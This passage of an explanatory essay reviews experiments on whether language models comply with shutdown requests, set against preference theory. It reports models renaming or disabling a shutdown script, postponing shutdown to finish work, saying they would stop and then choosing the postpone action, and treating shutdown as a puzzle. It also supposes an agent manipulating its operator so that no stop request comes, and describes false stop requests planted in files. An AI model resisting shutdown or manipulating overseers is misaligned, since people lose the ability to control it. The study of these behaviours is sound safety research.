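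Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were unsure what the user wanted. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they describe a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing the task. They ran most versions 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. This standard is stricter than Schlatter and colleagues', because a model that looked around first and then shut down would count as not complying.

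| What the model had been told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run when it had only the first instruction to comply. It never did so with the clearest instructions, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. The Google DeepMind team also tried the original experiment's clarified prompts in its own version of the test. Those prompts worked less well than the team's own, which suggests that small differences in wording matter a great deal.

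Even 1,000 runs without resistance do not rule out rare failures, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda warn that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

### What the frequencies tell us about preference

Thornley's definition implies that a model that resists shutdown 95 percent of the time has no preference between resisting and shutting down. If we instead follow Debreu and say that a model prefers whatever it chooses more than half the time, o3 and GPT-5 preferred to resist at first and preferred to shut down once told to. But the new instruction also changed the options, from finishing or abandoning the user's task to following or breaking the user's instruction about shutdown. A model with stable preferences can therefore behave differently before and after the instruction.

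A preference for doing what the user wants would explain most of the results. Suppose Gemini works out what the user wants in each run and then does it. If it concludes in 93 percent of runs that the user wants the answers more than the shutdown, it will comply immediately in only 7 percent, even though it acts on its preference every time. The 7 percent would then measure how it interprets the instructions. Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation fairly well. When it was told to comply and didn't, it always wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its work.

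In 89 percent of those same runs, Gemini's output also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model that treats avoiding shutdown as a puzzle to solve may act quite differently when the shutdown is real.

One commenter on the post disputes that ambiguity is the best explanation. He argues that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, and that the clearer instructions only outweighed this reasoning. Another replies that the models may have reasoned only that shutdown would stop this particular task, which wouldn't show a general drive to keep running. The first commenter answers that this is the kind of reasoning that worried him, because a model that thinks harder will notice that it applies to many tasks.

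Both sides agree that the models preferred to finish the task and acted on that preference in most runs. They disagree about which preferences a model will have without instructions about shutdown. That disagreement matters more for the First Theorem's conditions than for the linking assumption. A model that resists shutdown until told not to may violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation in the way that Thorstad described. Showing a failure of the linking assumption would require runs in which a model concludes that it should shut down and then carries on.

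### Shutdown requests to newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven recent models in *ShutdownMod* (2026), among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing software work and observed what each model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Two collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, are sets of test problems, and the third, SWE-chat, consists of real developers' sessions.

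A request to stop might come from the operator or from text planted by an attacker, an ambiguity that the maths tests left open. In the tests on SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and SWE-chat, each model could check a digital signature before deciding whether to comply. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

In smaller runs without the check, each model faced 300 genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. In a separate test, the researchers hid 32 false requests per model in files and other data that the model read while working, and stopping in response was a mistake.

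| Model | Didn't comply, with check | Didn't comply, without check | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

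Fable 5 seems to want to obey its operator and to be careful about who its operator is. It ignored 23% of the genuine requests without the check and none with it. Someone who saw only the result without the check might have concluded that it sometimes resists shutdown for its own reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly every genuine request but also stopped for most of the false ones, so its high compliance is weak evidence that it prefers to obey its operator in particular.

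Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the noncompliant responses, or less than 1 percent of all tests, came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models cited unfinished work. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. A model like this ranks finishing its work above stopping and acts on that ranking, so it satisfies the linking assumption even though it disobeys its operator.

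Other responses are harder to reconcile with the assumption. In 18.5 percent of the SWE-chat failures for which Biyani and colleagues classified a stated reason, the model agreed to stop, didn't ask for more time or mention unfinished work, and then chose the action for postponing shutdown. If its agreement expressed its preference, it didn't choose what it preferred. But it may have misunderstood what the action did and been trying to choose what it preferred. In about half of the SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason, so there is no statement to compare with its action. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

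Noncompliance rates varied widely between situations. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 percent of the plainest requests to stop, compared with 6.1 percent of all requests. On Terminal-Bench, its noncompliance rate fell from 21.6 percent for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9 percent for those near the end, mainly because it called the later requests suspicious less often. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 percent for early requests to 6.1 percent for late ones. These patterns suggest that much of the variation comes from context rather than random error. To separate the two properly, researchers would have to send a model the same request at the same point many times, but these tests mostly varied the request or its position.

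The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour, at least for software work.

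The models could not choose Prevent in any of these 63,000 tests, because the request had already arrived. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, as Schlatter and colleagues did, so that a model could tamper with it. Biyani and colleagues also gave the models their goals in the prompt, so their results don't show how a model would respond if shutdown interfered with a goal it had acquired in training.
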